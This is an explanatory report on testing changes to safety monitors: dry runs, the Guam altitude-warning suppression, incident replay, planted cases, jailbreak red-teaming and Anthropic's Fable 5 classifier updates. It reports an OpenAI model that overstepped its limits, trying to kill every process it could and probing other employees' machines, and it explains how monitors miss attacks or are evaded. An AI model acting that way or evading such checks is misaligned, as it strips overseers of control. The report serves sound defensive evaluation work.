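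Finally, shadow mode doesn't run the code that withholds a reply, writes the refusal and passes the user to a person or a weaker model, so that code may run for the first time when the monitor makes its first real block. The labelling fault in Wu's monitor, for example, appeared only once enforcement began. Engineers can test this code earlier by turning enforcement on for a few test accounts and sending requests that the candidate should block. They should also make the fallback fail, to see whether the request then goes through unchecked or the user never gets an answer.

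## Can a dry run show that the monitor still catches real danger?

A dry run on ordinary traffic usually can't show that the monitor still catches real danger. If a monitor raises no alarm for a month, the log looks the same whether nothing dangerous happened or the monitor stopped working. A low flag rate is just as ambiguous. Anthropic's jailbreak monitor flagged 0.05% of traffic in shadow mode, and a fault that disabled part of it would have lowered that rate, which would have looked like an improvement.

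Reviewing the cases where two settings disagree helps only if some of those cases involve real danger. When danger is rare, every alarm that a looser candidate setting removes during the test may be false, so the candidate seems to reduce false alarms without missing any real danger. The US aviation authority kept a warning system on such a setting for two and a half years, until an airliner crashed in the area where the system gave no warnings.

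### The altitude warning at Guam

The minimum safe altitude warning is software in air traffic control radar systems that compares each aircraft's current and predicted height with the terrain and the normal approach to the runway. If an aircraft is too low, or soon will be, the controller sees and hears an alert and can warn the crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) installed the software at Guam, a US island in the Pacific, in 1990, where it covered the area within 55 nautical miles of the radar.

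Controllers there received many alerts they considered false. In March 1993, staff prepared new settings that suppressed every alert within 54 nautical miles. This left only a ring one mile wide active, about 4% of the original area, and the airport was far inside the silent part. The change took effect in February 1995. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, later reconstructed the history in its *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997). Staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre had reportedly agreed to use the setting until they found a better solution, but no document recorded the agreement.

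On the night of 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 descended too early and hit high ground about three miles from the airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The NTSB's accident report, *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), gives the crew's errors as the probable cause. The captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach, and the other two crew members had not effectively checked his actions. The report lists the FAA's deliberate suppression of the warning and poor management of the system as a contributing factor.

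The FAA had several chances to correct the setting before the crash:

- **January 1994.** In 1989 an airliner had struck power cables near Kansas City, in an area where the FAA had suppressed the same warning to reduce false alerts. The NTSB recommended keeping such areas small, and the FAA revised its guidance. The NTSB closed the recommendation in January 1994, the month in which the FAA delivered the new software to Guam.
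- **July 1995.** An FAA evaluation of the Guam facility noted the suppression, but only as an "informational" item that needed no follow-up. The FAA had no established policy on operating the warning.
- **July 1995 again.** Guam was also part of a national review of the warning's settings at 190 facilities, which followed a fatal crash near Washington. The suppression survived that too.
- **April 1996.** A software update carried the setting over.
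- **April 1997.** A second evaluation of the facility didn't mention it.

As NTSB describes them, none of these checks included a test of whether a low-flying aircraft would trigger an alert.

The change would probably have passed a dry run on ordinary traffic. Even with better settings after the crash, Guam had about 18 false alerts a day. At that rate, a month of recorded flights would contain about 540 alerts, and the 1993 setting would have removed nearly all of them. If no aircraft had come dangerously low that month, every removal would have been correct, but the test would have included no dangerous cases and so could not have shown whether the new setting would miss one.

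Staff at the FAA's technical centre obtained that information after the crash by replaying the flight. The NTSB's *Airplane Performance Study* (1998) describes how they removed the suppression and gave the software a flight path matching the radar record. In repeated runs, the alert appeared as the aircraft passed 1,700 feet, about 64 seconds before impact.

The replay tested the software, but people would still have had to act on the alert. The approach controller would have had to relay it to the airport tower controller, who would then have had to warn the crew. The NTSB concluded that 64 seconds was enough time for this. A second, simpler warning system at the same facility gives some reason for doubt, though the evidence is weak. It displayed an alert six seconds before impact, and the approach controller, who wasn't watching the flight, didn't act on it. That alert was silent and came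 almost a minute later than the suppressed one would have, so he might have responded differently to an early, audible alert.

The FAA restored the warning 17 days after the crash, with settings adjusted to reduce false alerts, so controllers could have had fewer false alerts without losing almost all of the warning.

### Replaying past incidents

The simplest way to include danger in a dry run is to replay records of past incidents. A team keeps the inputs from every known attack, accident or near miss and tests each proposed parameter change on them before it takes effect. If the records are complete, the test gives a miss rate, because the team knows that the monitor should flag every case.

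Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers had sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used only attackers whose exchanges had never been used for training. With each classifier again set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best classifier that reads the model's internal activity. Publishing both numbers for one threshold is much more useful than publishing either alone. They acknowledge that the 1.4% may be slightly too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, even if part of a harmful answer had already appeared.

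A collection of past incidents unavoidably leaves out whatever every earlier monitor and reviewer missed, and the attacks in it were designed to beat older defences. A good result shows that the candidate can still catch these known incidents, but it is weaker evidence that the candidate would catch what an attacker tries next.

In 2026, OpenAI used incident replay to decide whether to restore access to a model that can work on its own for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company had given some staff access, then paused it after the model took unwanted actions that existing tests had not revealed. One problem was that the safeguards judged each action separately, while some harm came from a series of actions that each looked acceptable. OpenAI built a new monitor that reads the whole series, pauses the session if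 it finds signs that the model is crossing a limit, and alerts the user, who can let the work continue.

The company then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and ran the model in them again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses low in severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious circumvention.

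OpenAI doesn't report the number of incidents, the catch rate or the false-alarm rate. It also warns in a footnote that the model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehaviour, because its behaviour is partly random and the recreated environments were imperfect. If a team reruns 20 incidents, the model misbehaves in 12 and the monitor catches 9, the catch rate is 9 out of 12, or 75%. The monitor had nothing to catch in the other eight runs, and counting them as successes would raise the rate to 85%. A team can avoid this problem by also testing the monitor on the original record of each incident, with no live model. This test is fair up to the point where the monitor would first have paused the session.

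A team that wants to know how dangerous a monitor's misses are should rate the severity of each one by what the action could have done. In one of the published misses, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. Both did little harm, partly because something other than the monitor prevented it.

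OpenAI used the failures it had observed to build new evaluations and improve its safeguards, and the replay also drew on situations where the model had failed. If the two sets of failures overlapped, the result mainly shows that the repairs worked on the problems that prompted them. That was worth checking before restoring access, but catching new kinds of misbehaviour is harder.

### Planting known dangerous cases

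A team that has too few past incidents can make its own dangerous cases. The FAA did this after the Guam crash by flying its own aircraft at 23 sites to see whether the altitude warning worked. The flights revealed an area near Florence, South Carolina, where the system was suppressing alerts without anyone's knowledge, according to the NTSB. The FAA had already recertified the warning at all 193 sites that had it. The recertification found a problem at Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar, but it apparently missed the one near Florence.

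A planted case can test the whole path from the danger to the person who must respond. In October 1996, a small aircraft crashed in Maryland, killing all three people on board. The altitude warning system had produced four alerts, but none of the controllers interviewed remembered seeing or hearing any. An investigator found the radar room's only loudspeaker for the alerts covered with heavy paper and what looked like masking tape. A software replay would not have revealed the covered loudspeaker. The NTSB recommended a daily sound test and inspection of the loudspeakers, and the FAA adopted the recommendation.

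Software monitors can fail in the same way. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that faults in the surrounding infrastructure could let attacks through, and they warn that configuration errors can make even a perfect classifier useless. They recommend testing the complete system, from the user's request to the final block.

One planted case is enough to reveal a monitor that has stopped raising alerts entirely. If a team sends one through every day, such a failure can go unnoticed for no more than about a day, compared with 30 months at Guam. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes far more, about 300 planted cases without a miss.

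Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5 model reports a result on this scale. The test used 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and in each episode the model had to develop a program that exploits one of them. The cybersecurity classifiers should have flagged all 410 episodes, and they flagged 407. The observed miss rate is 0.7%, but by the same reasoning as the rule of three, the true rate could be as high as 1.9%.

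Even that range may be too narrow. The total of 410 episodes is consistent with 41 flaws, each attempted five times in two versions of the test, which would make many episodes near repeats. If the classifiers' success depends mostly on the flaw, the effective sample size is closer to 41 than to 410.

The flags came after an average of 27 turns, in a test that allowed up to 300. A verdict of "flagged" therefore doesn't show how much useful work the model did first. Anthropic argues that it was too little to matter, because Fable 5 passes flagged requests to a weaker model, and Fable 5's results on cybersecurity tasks were almost the same as the weaker model's. A team that plants cases should record whether and when the monitor flagged each one.

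This test measures how often the monitor misses openly dangerous tasks, which makes it the right test for a monitor that has lost part of its coverage. It doesn't cover attackers who disguise their requests.

### Paying people to attack the monitor

Red-teaming means asking people to attack a system so that its owners can find its weaknesses before real attackers do. Unlike records and planted cases, these people adapt to the monitor's verdicts.

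Cunningham and colleagues tested each version of their jailbreak monitor by giving participants access to a protected model and eight questions about weapons of mass destruction. Participants tried to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all eight. The largest reward ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round. Language models graded each answer against a list of the important details in an unprotected model's answer, and an answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unprotected model's. A method that succeeded on more than five of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

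Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in the final system during an estimated 1,736 hours of work and about 198,000 attempts. Finding it took 30 hours. No participant found a universal jailbreak. The table compares the final system with the three earlier designs.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 attempts | Methods that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
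| Older design, with separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Two stages, both separate classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the earlier two-stage design's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. The results therefore suggest that the final system improves on the oldest design, but they don't show whether it improves on the earlier two-stage design.

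Attempts also aren't independent, and conditions changed between rounds. For the two most recent designs, attackers received sample questions with their grading lists, and the rewards favoured universal methods more strongly. These changes probably made the attackers more effective. If so, the later results are somewhat more impressive than they look from the raw rates.

Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts on the earlier two-stage design, almost three times as many as on the final system, without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert attackers outside the programme then found some, with substantial effort. A red-team result depends on who took part, what tools they had and how long they tried, so a team should publish all three along with the number of successes.

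Red-teaming cannot provide a miss rate for live use either. The final system's rate of 0.5 per 100,000 describes attempts by people paid to look for one kind of success. Real attackers have other aims and skills, and nobody knows how many there are. A team can, however, compare the effort needed to break each version under the same conditions.

### What Anthropic published about Fable 5

Anthropic's changes to Fable 5's classifiers illustrate these kinds of evidence. The company released the model on 9 June 2026 with deliberately broad classifiers and a much larger safety margin for cybersecurity than at any earlier launch. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs acknowledged that the classifiers would block some harmless requests at first.

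It makes sense to start strict because users can complain about false alarms, while a miss may leave no trace. But this works only if users can see the verdict. Fable 5 at first gave weaker answers to requests about building advanced AI models without telling users, so they had no way to report false alarms. Anthropic estimated that this would affect 0.03% of traffic. After a day of criticism, the company decided to make these interventions visible.

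The evidence about misses at launch came from the 410 planted episodes and from red-teaming. Anthropic said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5* that an external reward programme had found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. CyberScoop noted that the company did not say whether testers had found partial ones. The US government learned of the Amazon researchers' bypass within three days of the launch. The bypass was not universal, so it did not contradict the red-team result. Anthropic classed it as minor because it gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do.

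By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier in response that blocked one known attack more than 99% of the time. That rate shows how often the classifier misses this attack, but not how often it misses others. The announcement doesn't say how many attempts the rate is based on, or how many more harmless coding requests the classifier flags. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong, but Anthropic gives no figures from their tests.

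The change on 7 August, made with advice from experts inside and outside the company, loosened the classifier instead. It cut biology fallbacks (requests diverted to a weaker model) by about 85%, which is a fall in the flag rate. Most of this was surely a fall in false alarms, since the old classifier had blocked nearly everything and most biology questions are harmless. But a faulty classifier that ignored 85% of biology requests at random would produce the same drop. Anthropic ruled this out with a separate check, which verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could serve both good and harmful ends. The company published no rate for that check, although it is the result that matters most for safety.

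A further update came with the next version of the model. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the change as 60% fewer false positives and attributes part of it to a new rule that lets users have the model look for software flaws, but not write programs that exploit them.

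A new rule changes what counts as an error. Suppose a classifier flags 100 harmless requests and 50 requests to find software flaws. If the team decides to allow requests to find flaws and the classifier stops flagging them, flags fall by a third, but the classifier is no better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones. Allowing those requests may be right, but that is a judgement about acceptable risk, which a dry run can't confirm. To measure accuracy, a team has to score the old and new classifiers against the same definition of danger.

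| Date in 2026 | Published result | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | 407 of 410 exploit-writing episodes flagged | Misses on openly dangerous tasks | Misses on disguised requests |
| 9 June | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours | Resistance to one group of attackers | Narrower bypasses and other attackers |
| 30 June | Reported bypass blocked in over 99% of cases | Misses on one known attack | Other attacks, and the number of extra false alarms |
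| 7 August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks in testing | Flags, mostly false alarms | The share of dangerous biology requests still caught |
| 1 September | 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives | False alarms, partly through a change of rule | Any change in misses |

The figures for the two loosening changes measure false alarms, and the figure for the tightening change measures misses. Each covers only the improvement the change was meant to bring. No figure shows whether loosening led to more misses or tightening to more false alarms. Companies have reasons to withhold some miss rates, since a detailed breakdown could help attackers choose where to attack. They could still give the full results to an outside evaluator, or publish one overall figure from a fixed set of planted cases.

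Such a figure would be especially useful because most of the pressure on a strict monitor is to loosen it. A founder whose company routes requests among AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Complaints like this are real evidence of false alarms, but nobody complains about a miss. The controllers at Guam were also right that many of their alerts were false. If a team writes down a minimum catch rate in advance and runs the same planted cases before and after every loosening, it can weigh the complaints against any measured drop in the catch rate.

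## What if the monitor changes its own settings?

A dry run normally tests one fixed setting. That isn't enough for a monitor that updates itself, because a week later it may have replaced the setting that passed. The updating rule, the procedure that turns recent data into new settings, stays the same, so the team has to test that too.

A team can test a monitor that changes its own settings by replaying old records in time order. The team starts the monitor at the beginning of a year of records, lets it update every week using only the data available by then, and scores each new setting on the following week. This tests 52 settings, but they all come from one history. If the updating rule goes badly wrong in one year out of ten, a single replay will probably miss the problem, even if the year contains millions of inputs. The team therefore needs several histories, including some in which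 it has planted attacks, sensor faults or sudden changes in traffic.

### A threshold set by an error target

The simplest self-adjusting monitor has one threshold and a target error rate. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies such a monitor for language models. A second model scores the output for safety after each word fragment, reasoning step or reply. The monitor raises an alarm at the first step where the score falls below the threshold, λ. A safe output therefore causes a false alarm if its score falls below λ even once.

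Their method, risk control, chooses λ from past outputs that people or a trusted model have labelled. Suppose a given λ would flag *k* of *n* safe outputs, and the target false-alarm rate is ε. The method takes the highest λ for which

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

With 199 safe outputs and a 5% target, the monitor may flag at most nine of them at threshold λ. This keeps the false-alarm rate within the target on average over the samples the team might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that flags too many safe outputs. A stricter version keeps the rate within the target for all but a chosen share of samples. If that share is 5%, an exact calculation allows only four false alarms among the 199, so the threshold is lower and the monitor misses more unsafe outputs.

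In tests on maths problems and harmful conversations, this method kept false alarms within the target. How much the monitor caught depended on the quality of the score. A scoring model trained for the task caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs, while the general-purpose classifier Llama Guard caught fewer than 80% of another. On the maths problems, with a false-alarm target of around 30%, the monitor caught over 90% of wrong answers when it used a trained scorer, but only about half when it used the answering model's own confidence. Meeting a false-alarm target therefore shows little about how much a monitor misses. The same method can cap misses instead, but then the team needs labelled dangerous outputs.

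The guarantee also assumes that the labelled outputs and the future ones come from the same source, so that their order makes no difference. New uses and new attacks break this assumption. Recalibrating often to keep up with them can raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose the monitor stops every output it flags, and the team recalibrates each week using only the outputs that finished. All of those scored above the current threshold, so the threshold has to rise to flag 5% of them. The monitor then flags 9.75% of all safe outputs. After ten calibrations it flags 40%, although the false-alarm rate measured each week is still 5%. Testing each threshold separately would never reveal the fault, because it is in the updating rule. The team can avoid it by letting the model finish some flagged outputs without showing them to the user, and including them, with the right weights, in the calibration data.

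### Adapting when the traffic changes

A monitor can also watch for a change in its traffic and adapt only when it finds one. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested both steps on four classifiers. The detector compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a reference sample and raises an alert if the two distributions differ too much. In 86.8% of 800 simulated streams, it raised an alert only after the change and raised none on a matching stream with no change. With the 100-score window, the alert came an average of about 40 inputs after the change.

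These were large changes, because the reference traffic was harmless and most of the new traffic was harmful. Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also caused problems. When Leong fed one classifier harmless traffic from five sources, including code and creative writing, the false alert rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. A monitor that adapts after every alert would therefore often change its settings in response to false alerts.

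The adaptation step did much worse than the detector. It uses conformal prediction, which lets a classifier answer "safe", "unsafe" or, when it is unsure, both. The aim is for the answer to include the true label 90% of the time, a share known as coverage. To restore coverage after a change, the system gives more weight to the calibration examples that most resemble the new traffic. These are the results when the new traffic consisted of reworded harmful prompts:

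| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After, without adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained further for this task | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The last three classifiers gained at most ten percentage points from adaptation on any of the three kinds of change tested. DeBERTa gained only two points when the new traffic consisted of attacks built to fool it.

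The failure was silent. Each classifier represents a text as a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the system had only 300 calibration examples. With so many numbers per example, a simple statistical model could separate the old texts from the new ones perfectly. It therefore treated every old example as completely unlike the new traffic and gave each the minimum weight. Equal weights change nothing, so the system carried on almost as before. A common check on weights is the effective sample size:

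effective sample size = (Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²

For 300 equal weights it is 300, the highest possible value, which engineers would normally read as a sign of health.

Compressing each list to 32 numbers restored coverage for one of the three kinds of change, real jailbreak prompts from public collections. Coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether compression restored coverage for the other two kinds. The test was also unusually hard, because every calibration example was harmless and every later one harmful. Leong also did not measure how often the adapted classifiers answered "both", which always includes the true label but is useless. A dry run of an adaptive monitor should therefore record whether each update changed any verdicts, how often the monitor declined to decide, and how well the new setting performed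 on labelled cases.

### Rules that take effect at once

Some systems write new rules as well as adjusting thresholds. *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (Slater, 2025) presents the Self-Improving Safety Framework, which starts with no rules. One language model judges each reply. When it finds a harmful one, a second language model writes a rule to block similar prompts, which the rule identifies either by a pattern of words or by their similarity to the original prompt. The rule takes effect immediately, with a software check of its format but no human approval. An operator can switch it off later.

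The first version of the paper reported no false alarms on 520 harmless prompts and called the system practical for real-world use. By the rule of three, the true false-alarm rate could still have been as high as 3/520, or about 0.6%. The latest version reports an average rate of 4.38% on 260 harmless prompts, over five runs that each began without rules. Slater changed the design between the two versions, so the figures describe different systems.

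The five runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2.39 percentage points. Each run faced the same attacks and harmless prompts, so the variation came from the rules that the model happened to write. If the rates roughly follow a bell curve, a sixth run could plausibly reach about 12%. The team could measure one run's rules very precisely by testing them on a million harmless prompts and still learn little about the next run's rules, so it needs more runs to test the model that writes them.

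One of the published rules shows how false alarms arise. The system wrote it after a prompt about teaching children to get and use firearms. The rule matches any text in which a word such as "teach" is closely followed by "children" or "kids", and then closely by a word such as "gun". It would also match a parent's question about how to teach kids gun safety.

In the latest version, 0.27% of attacks succeeded, but Slater attributes this low rate mostly to the judging model, which withholds harmful replies whether or not a rule exists. In a separate test, the system wrote 159 rules from half of the attacks, and Slater then froze them. The frozen rules blocked 178 of the other 260 attacks and 6 of 260 harmless prompts. The judging model caught 81 of the 82 attacks that got past the rules. The main benefit of the rules is speed, since they take about 15 milliseconds per prompt and the judging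 model takes about a second.

That makes it hard to justify activating a new rule immediately. While the rule waits for a test, the judging model still stops the attacks the rule would block, only more slowly. At 15 milliseconds per prompt, replaying 10,000 harmless prompts through the whole set of rules would take two and a half minutes. A short replay would also give some protection against attackers who provoke the system into writing broad rules that block legitimate users, a danger that Slater raises but did not test. The experiments used only direct, single-message attacks from one public collection, so they did not test disguised requests or long conversations.

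### Making a revision wait for evidence

*Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (Lanotte, 2026) takes the opposite approach, in which an AI system may propose any revision but a separate program with fixed rules controls whether it takes effect. The current version stays in force while the candidate runs beside it, as in shadow mode. Only cases that arise after the program has selected the candidate count as evidence, so the data that made the candidate look good cannot also be used to approve it.

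The program activates the candidate once a lower limit on its success rate reaches the required level. After *q* completed cases, the limit is

lower limit = observed success rate − √(ln(1/δ_*q*) / 2*q*)

Here δ_*q* is the share of the permitted error given to the *q*th look, which gets smaller with each look.

The paper's main example, which uses simulated data, is a monitor of how hospital staff respond to low-oxygen alarms. The incumbent expects a recorded response within three time steps, and the candidate would allow eight. At least 90% of alarms must get a response in time. One alarm in ten is critical under the hospital's protocol. With the candidate's longer limit, staff respond in time to 60% of critical alarms and 99% of the others:

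| Alarms | Number per 1,000 | Response in time | No response in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Other | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

The overall rate is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.951, comfortably above the requirement, but 40 of the 49 failures expected per 1,000 alarms involve critical alarms. A program that tested only the overall rate activated the candidate after 3,321 alarms. When the program also required 90% on critical alarms, it had still not activated the candidate by the end of the 30,000-alarm run. Testing the overall rate for longer would not have helped, because more data would only confirm that it is about 95%.

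The proposing system was a statistical model trained to predict how far each candidate's overall rate would exceed the requirement. It was not designed to hide this failure, but its inputs did not include the result for critical alarms. In a further simulation, it revised the monitor repeatedly while responses to critical alarms got worse. In 27 of 100 histories, testing only the overall rate led to at least one activation while the critical rate was below 90%. Testing both rates led to no such activations.

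The protection is slow because the program needs 928 critical alarms to establish a 90% rate, even if staff respond to every one. The rule of three would need only 30, but it assumes independent cases and a single look at the end. If one alarm in 100 is critical, collecting 928 critical alarms takes about 92,800 alarms in total. Good candidates can also fail to qualify. In one experiment, a candidate with a true critical rate of 92% did not qualify in any of 100 runs. Lanotte's program tests only one candidate for each version in force, so a candidate that never qualifies blocks all later ones and leaves an outdated version in place.

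Passing the test guarantees nothing about later cases. Lanotte points out that the same records up to the moment of activation can be followed by different futures. To apply the result to live use, the team must assume that conditions will stay stable, and must keep measuring in case they don't.

### Many candidates, one test

An automated system can propose far more candidates than a human team, which makes it more likely that a useless one will pass by chance. If 50 useless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 92%. The candidate the system picks will also look better than it is, because the system picked it partly for a lucky test result.

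Lanotte simulated this by picking the best-looking of eight candidates. The chosen candidate's true success rate was 89.9%, just below the required 90%. An ordinary statistical test on fresh cases, repeated as the data came in, wrongly approved it in 190 of 1,000 runs. Two tests that corrected for repeated checking approved it in none.

Fresh dangerous cases are scarce, so a team will want to reuse the same ones. Feng, Pennello and colleagues, several of them from the US Food and Drug Administration, examined this problem for medical software in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). A developer who sees the score after each test can unintentionally fit later versions to quirks of the test set. Changes that would fail on new patients then pass the test.

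Their remedy begins by telling the developer only whether each candidate passed. Even that reveals something, because the developer may propose one candidate after a pass and a different one after a failure. There is one possible first candidate, two possible second candidates and four possible third ones. Over ten tests this makes

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023

possible candidates, although the developer submits only ten. The standard correction divides the permitted 5% error among all 1,023, which leaves about 0.005% for each. Many good changes would fail such a demanding test. Feng and colleagues make it less severe in two ways. When a candidate passes, its share of the permitted error goes to later candidates, and the calculation takes account of how similar successive versions are. In their experiments, this approved substantially more good changes while still controlling the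 risk of approving a bad one.

The same problem affects a fixed set of planted attacks, which is otherwise a good check on whether a monitor has become too loose. If the updating rule can use the results, it may produce settings that catch those attacks and little else. The team should keep the attacks out of the training data, give the updating system only a pass or fail result, and replace some of the attacks regularly.

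### Drift through acceptable steps

A series of changes can do harm even if every test is accurate. Most approval rules allow a small loss on one measure in return for a gain on another, and small losses add up. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. It can happen when each new drug only has to be not much worse than the one before. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated bio-creep for software that updates repeatedly.

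One rule allowed either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly clears) to fall by up to five percentage points if the other improved. Each proposed version lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25 points, alternating which one fell. Every step was acceptable under the rule, but every two steps lowered both measures by 1.25 points. After 20 steps, software that began at 90% on both would be at 77.5% on both.

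When the simulated approval rule compared each version only with the last approved one, both measures ended well below where they had started. Requiring each version to be acceptable against every previously approved version kept the drift under control. In the example, this requirement blocks the second step because that version is worse than the original on both measures.

Comparing every candidate with the original alone is simpler, but if the software has improved by ten points since its release, a candidate that loses all ten can still pass. In a simulation where proposals first improved and then alternately declined and improved, this policy did worst of those compared. Comparing with the latest version gave the best average performance there, because its less strict test let more improvements through. The stricter policies offer guarantees, but these assume that the patients and the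 data source stay the same.

Rules that accumulate can cause the same kind of drift. Slater's system wrote about 240 rules per run, and together they blocked 4.38% of harmless prompts, an average of about 0.02% per rule. A test that rejected any rule with a false-alarm rate above 0.1% would have passed a typical rule. The team has to test the whole collection after each addition, against a limit on the total false-alarm rate. It also has to remove rules that no longer match anything, since Slater's collection only grows.

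A team can measure drift directly by continuing to run the original setting in shadow mode and reading the cases where its results differ from those of the current setting.

### Limits that no update can cross

The team can also fix outer limits that the updating rule cannot change. In Lanotte's design, people set the allowed range for each parameter and the alarms the monitor must always cover before it goes into service. The program rejects any proposal outside those limits before analyzing the data. When the proposing system generated a proposal to drop the required response to critical alarms, the program rejected it without running a statistical test. A similar rule against any setting that silences the altitude warning near the runway would have excluded the setting at Guam.

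Fixed limits on a monitor's settings also make testing easier. If a monitor compares an unchanged score with one threshold, loosening the threshold can add misses but never remove any. A dry run at the loosest permitted threshold therefore gives the worst miss rate that any permitted setting would have had on the same inputs. For an oxygen alarm with two parameters, the worst case is the lowest permitted threshold combined with the longest permitted delay. If a system writes its own rules, they can't be ordered from strictest to loosest in this way, so there is no single worst setting to test.

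Where engineers can describe the guarded system in equations, they can go further and prove that every permitted setting is safe. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, do this with a shield, a monitor that overrides any action it cannot show to be safe. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a given point. The shield lets the train accelerate only if it could still brake in time afterwards. At speed *v* and with a guaranteed braking rate *b*, the stopping distance is

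*v*² / 2*b*

At first the shield uses a cautious figure for the train's braking rate. If the guaranteed rate is 0.4 metres per second squared, a train at 20 metres per second needs 500 metres to stop. If measurements later establish a rate of at least 0.8, it needs 250 metres, and the shield can let it keep its speed for longer. The proof covers every value of *b* in advance, so the shield can relax its limits during the journey without a new proof.

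The remaining risk is that a measurement error makes the brakes seem better than they are. The designers set a total budget for this risk, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses part of it. When too little is left for an estimate, the shield skips that update. The shield subtracts a margin from each estimate to allow for error, and averaging more measurements makes the margin smaller for the same risk. If measurements of the braking rate have a standard deviation of 0.1 and one estimate uses the whole budget, the margin is about 0.48 for a single measurement and 0.048 for the average of 100.

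The shield must not choose measurements by their values or reuse them in a later round of decisions. Otherwise it could measure the brakes ten times, keep the most favorable result and approve an unsafe speed, which is another form of the selection error.

The proof holds only if its model of the train is accurate. The model assumes that the actual acceleration is a fixed linear function of the commanded one, and that measurement errors are independent and follow a bell curve of known width. If the rails become wet halfway through the journey, the function changes, and the earlier measurements overstate how well the brakes work. If the sensor always reads 0.1 too high, averaging a thousand readings does not reduce that error. Another version of the model allows for hills, but it needs known limits on the slope's effect and on how fast that effect can change along the track.

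Engineers can check such assumptions against recorded journeys, so a dry run is useful even for a monitor with a proof. A chatbot's monitor has no comparable equation for what attackers will write next. Its designers can still follow the shield's approach by starting strict, loosening only as evidence accumulates, and giving each change a share of a fixed total risk.

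## How do software engineers release changes in stages, and what has gone wrong?

A staged rollout limits how many people a faulty change can reach before someone notices. Large software companies have long released code this way. Some of their worst outages came from changes that skipped the stages because the companies treated them as data or settings rather than code. Several of those changes were updates to security monitors.

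### From a small group to everyone

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for millions of websites. Graham-Cumming (2019), in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*, describes how the company released its software at the time. A new version went first to a data centre that only employees used, then to one serving a small number of non-paying customers. It then went to three "canary" data centres around the world, which also served paying customers, and finally to everyone. The process took hours or days.

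According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), each team defines before the first stage which measurements show success or failure, how quickly the rollout will widen and what happens if a stage fails. Software then carries out the plan and automatically restores the old version if a measurement crosses its limit.

Typical health measures are crashes, error messages, response time and processor use. For a monitor, the team would add the flag rate. Some faults take time to appear, so each stage includes a waiting period, which engineers call bake time.

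The team also needs a comparison group that still has the incumbent. Errors rise and fall during the day for many reasons, so a rise after the change may have another cause. If errors rise only where the candidate is active, the candidate is much more likely to be the cause. The two groups should be alike, which is hard to arrange if the group that gets the candidate first consists of employees.

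A small first stage can reveal large faults quickly but may take weeks to reveal small ones. In the worked example, the candidate raises the flag rate from 0.05% to 0.06%. If it acts on 1% of a million exchanges a day, it flags about six a day, compared with five for the incumbent. Detecting that difference would take about 415,000 exchanges, or six weeks, even with all the other traffic as the comparison group. Shadow mode took only 2.6 hours because both settings ran on the same exchanges. But a candidate that crashed on every exchange would cause about seven errors in its first minute, enough for an alarm to detect easily.

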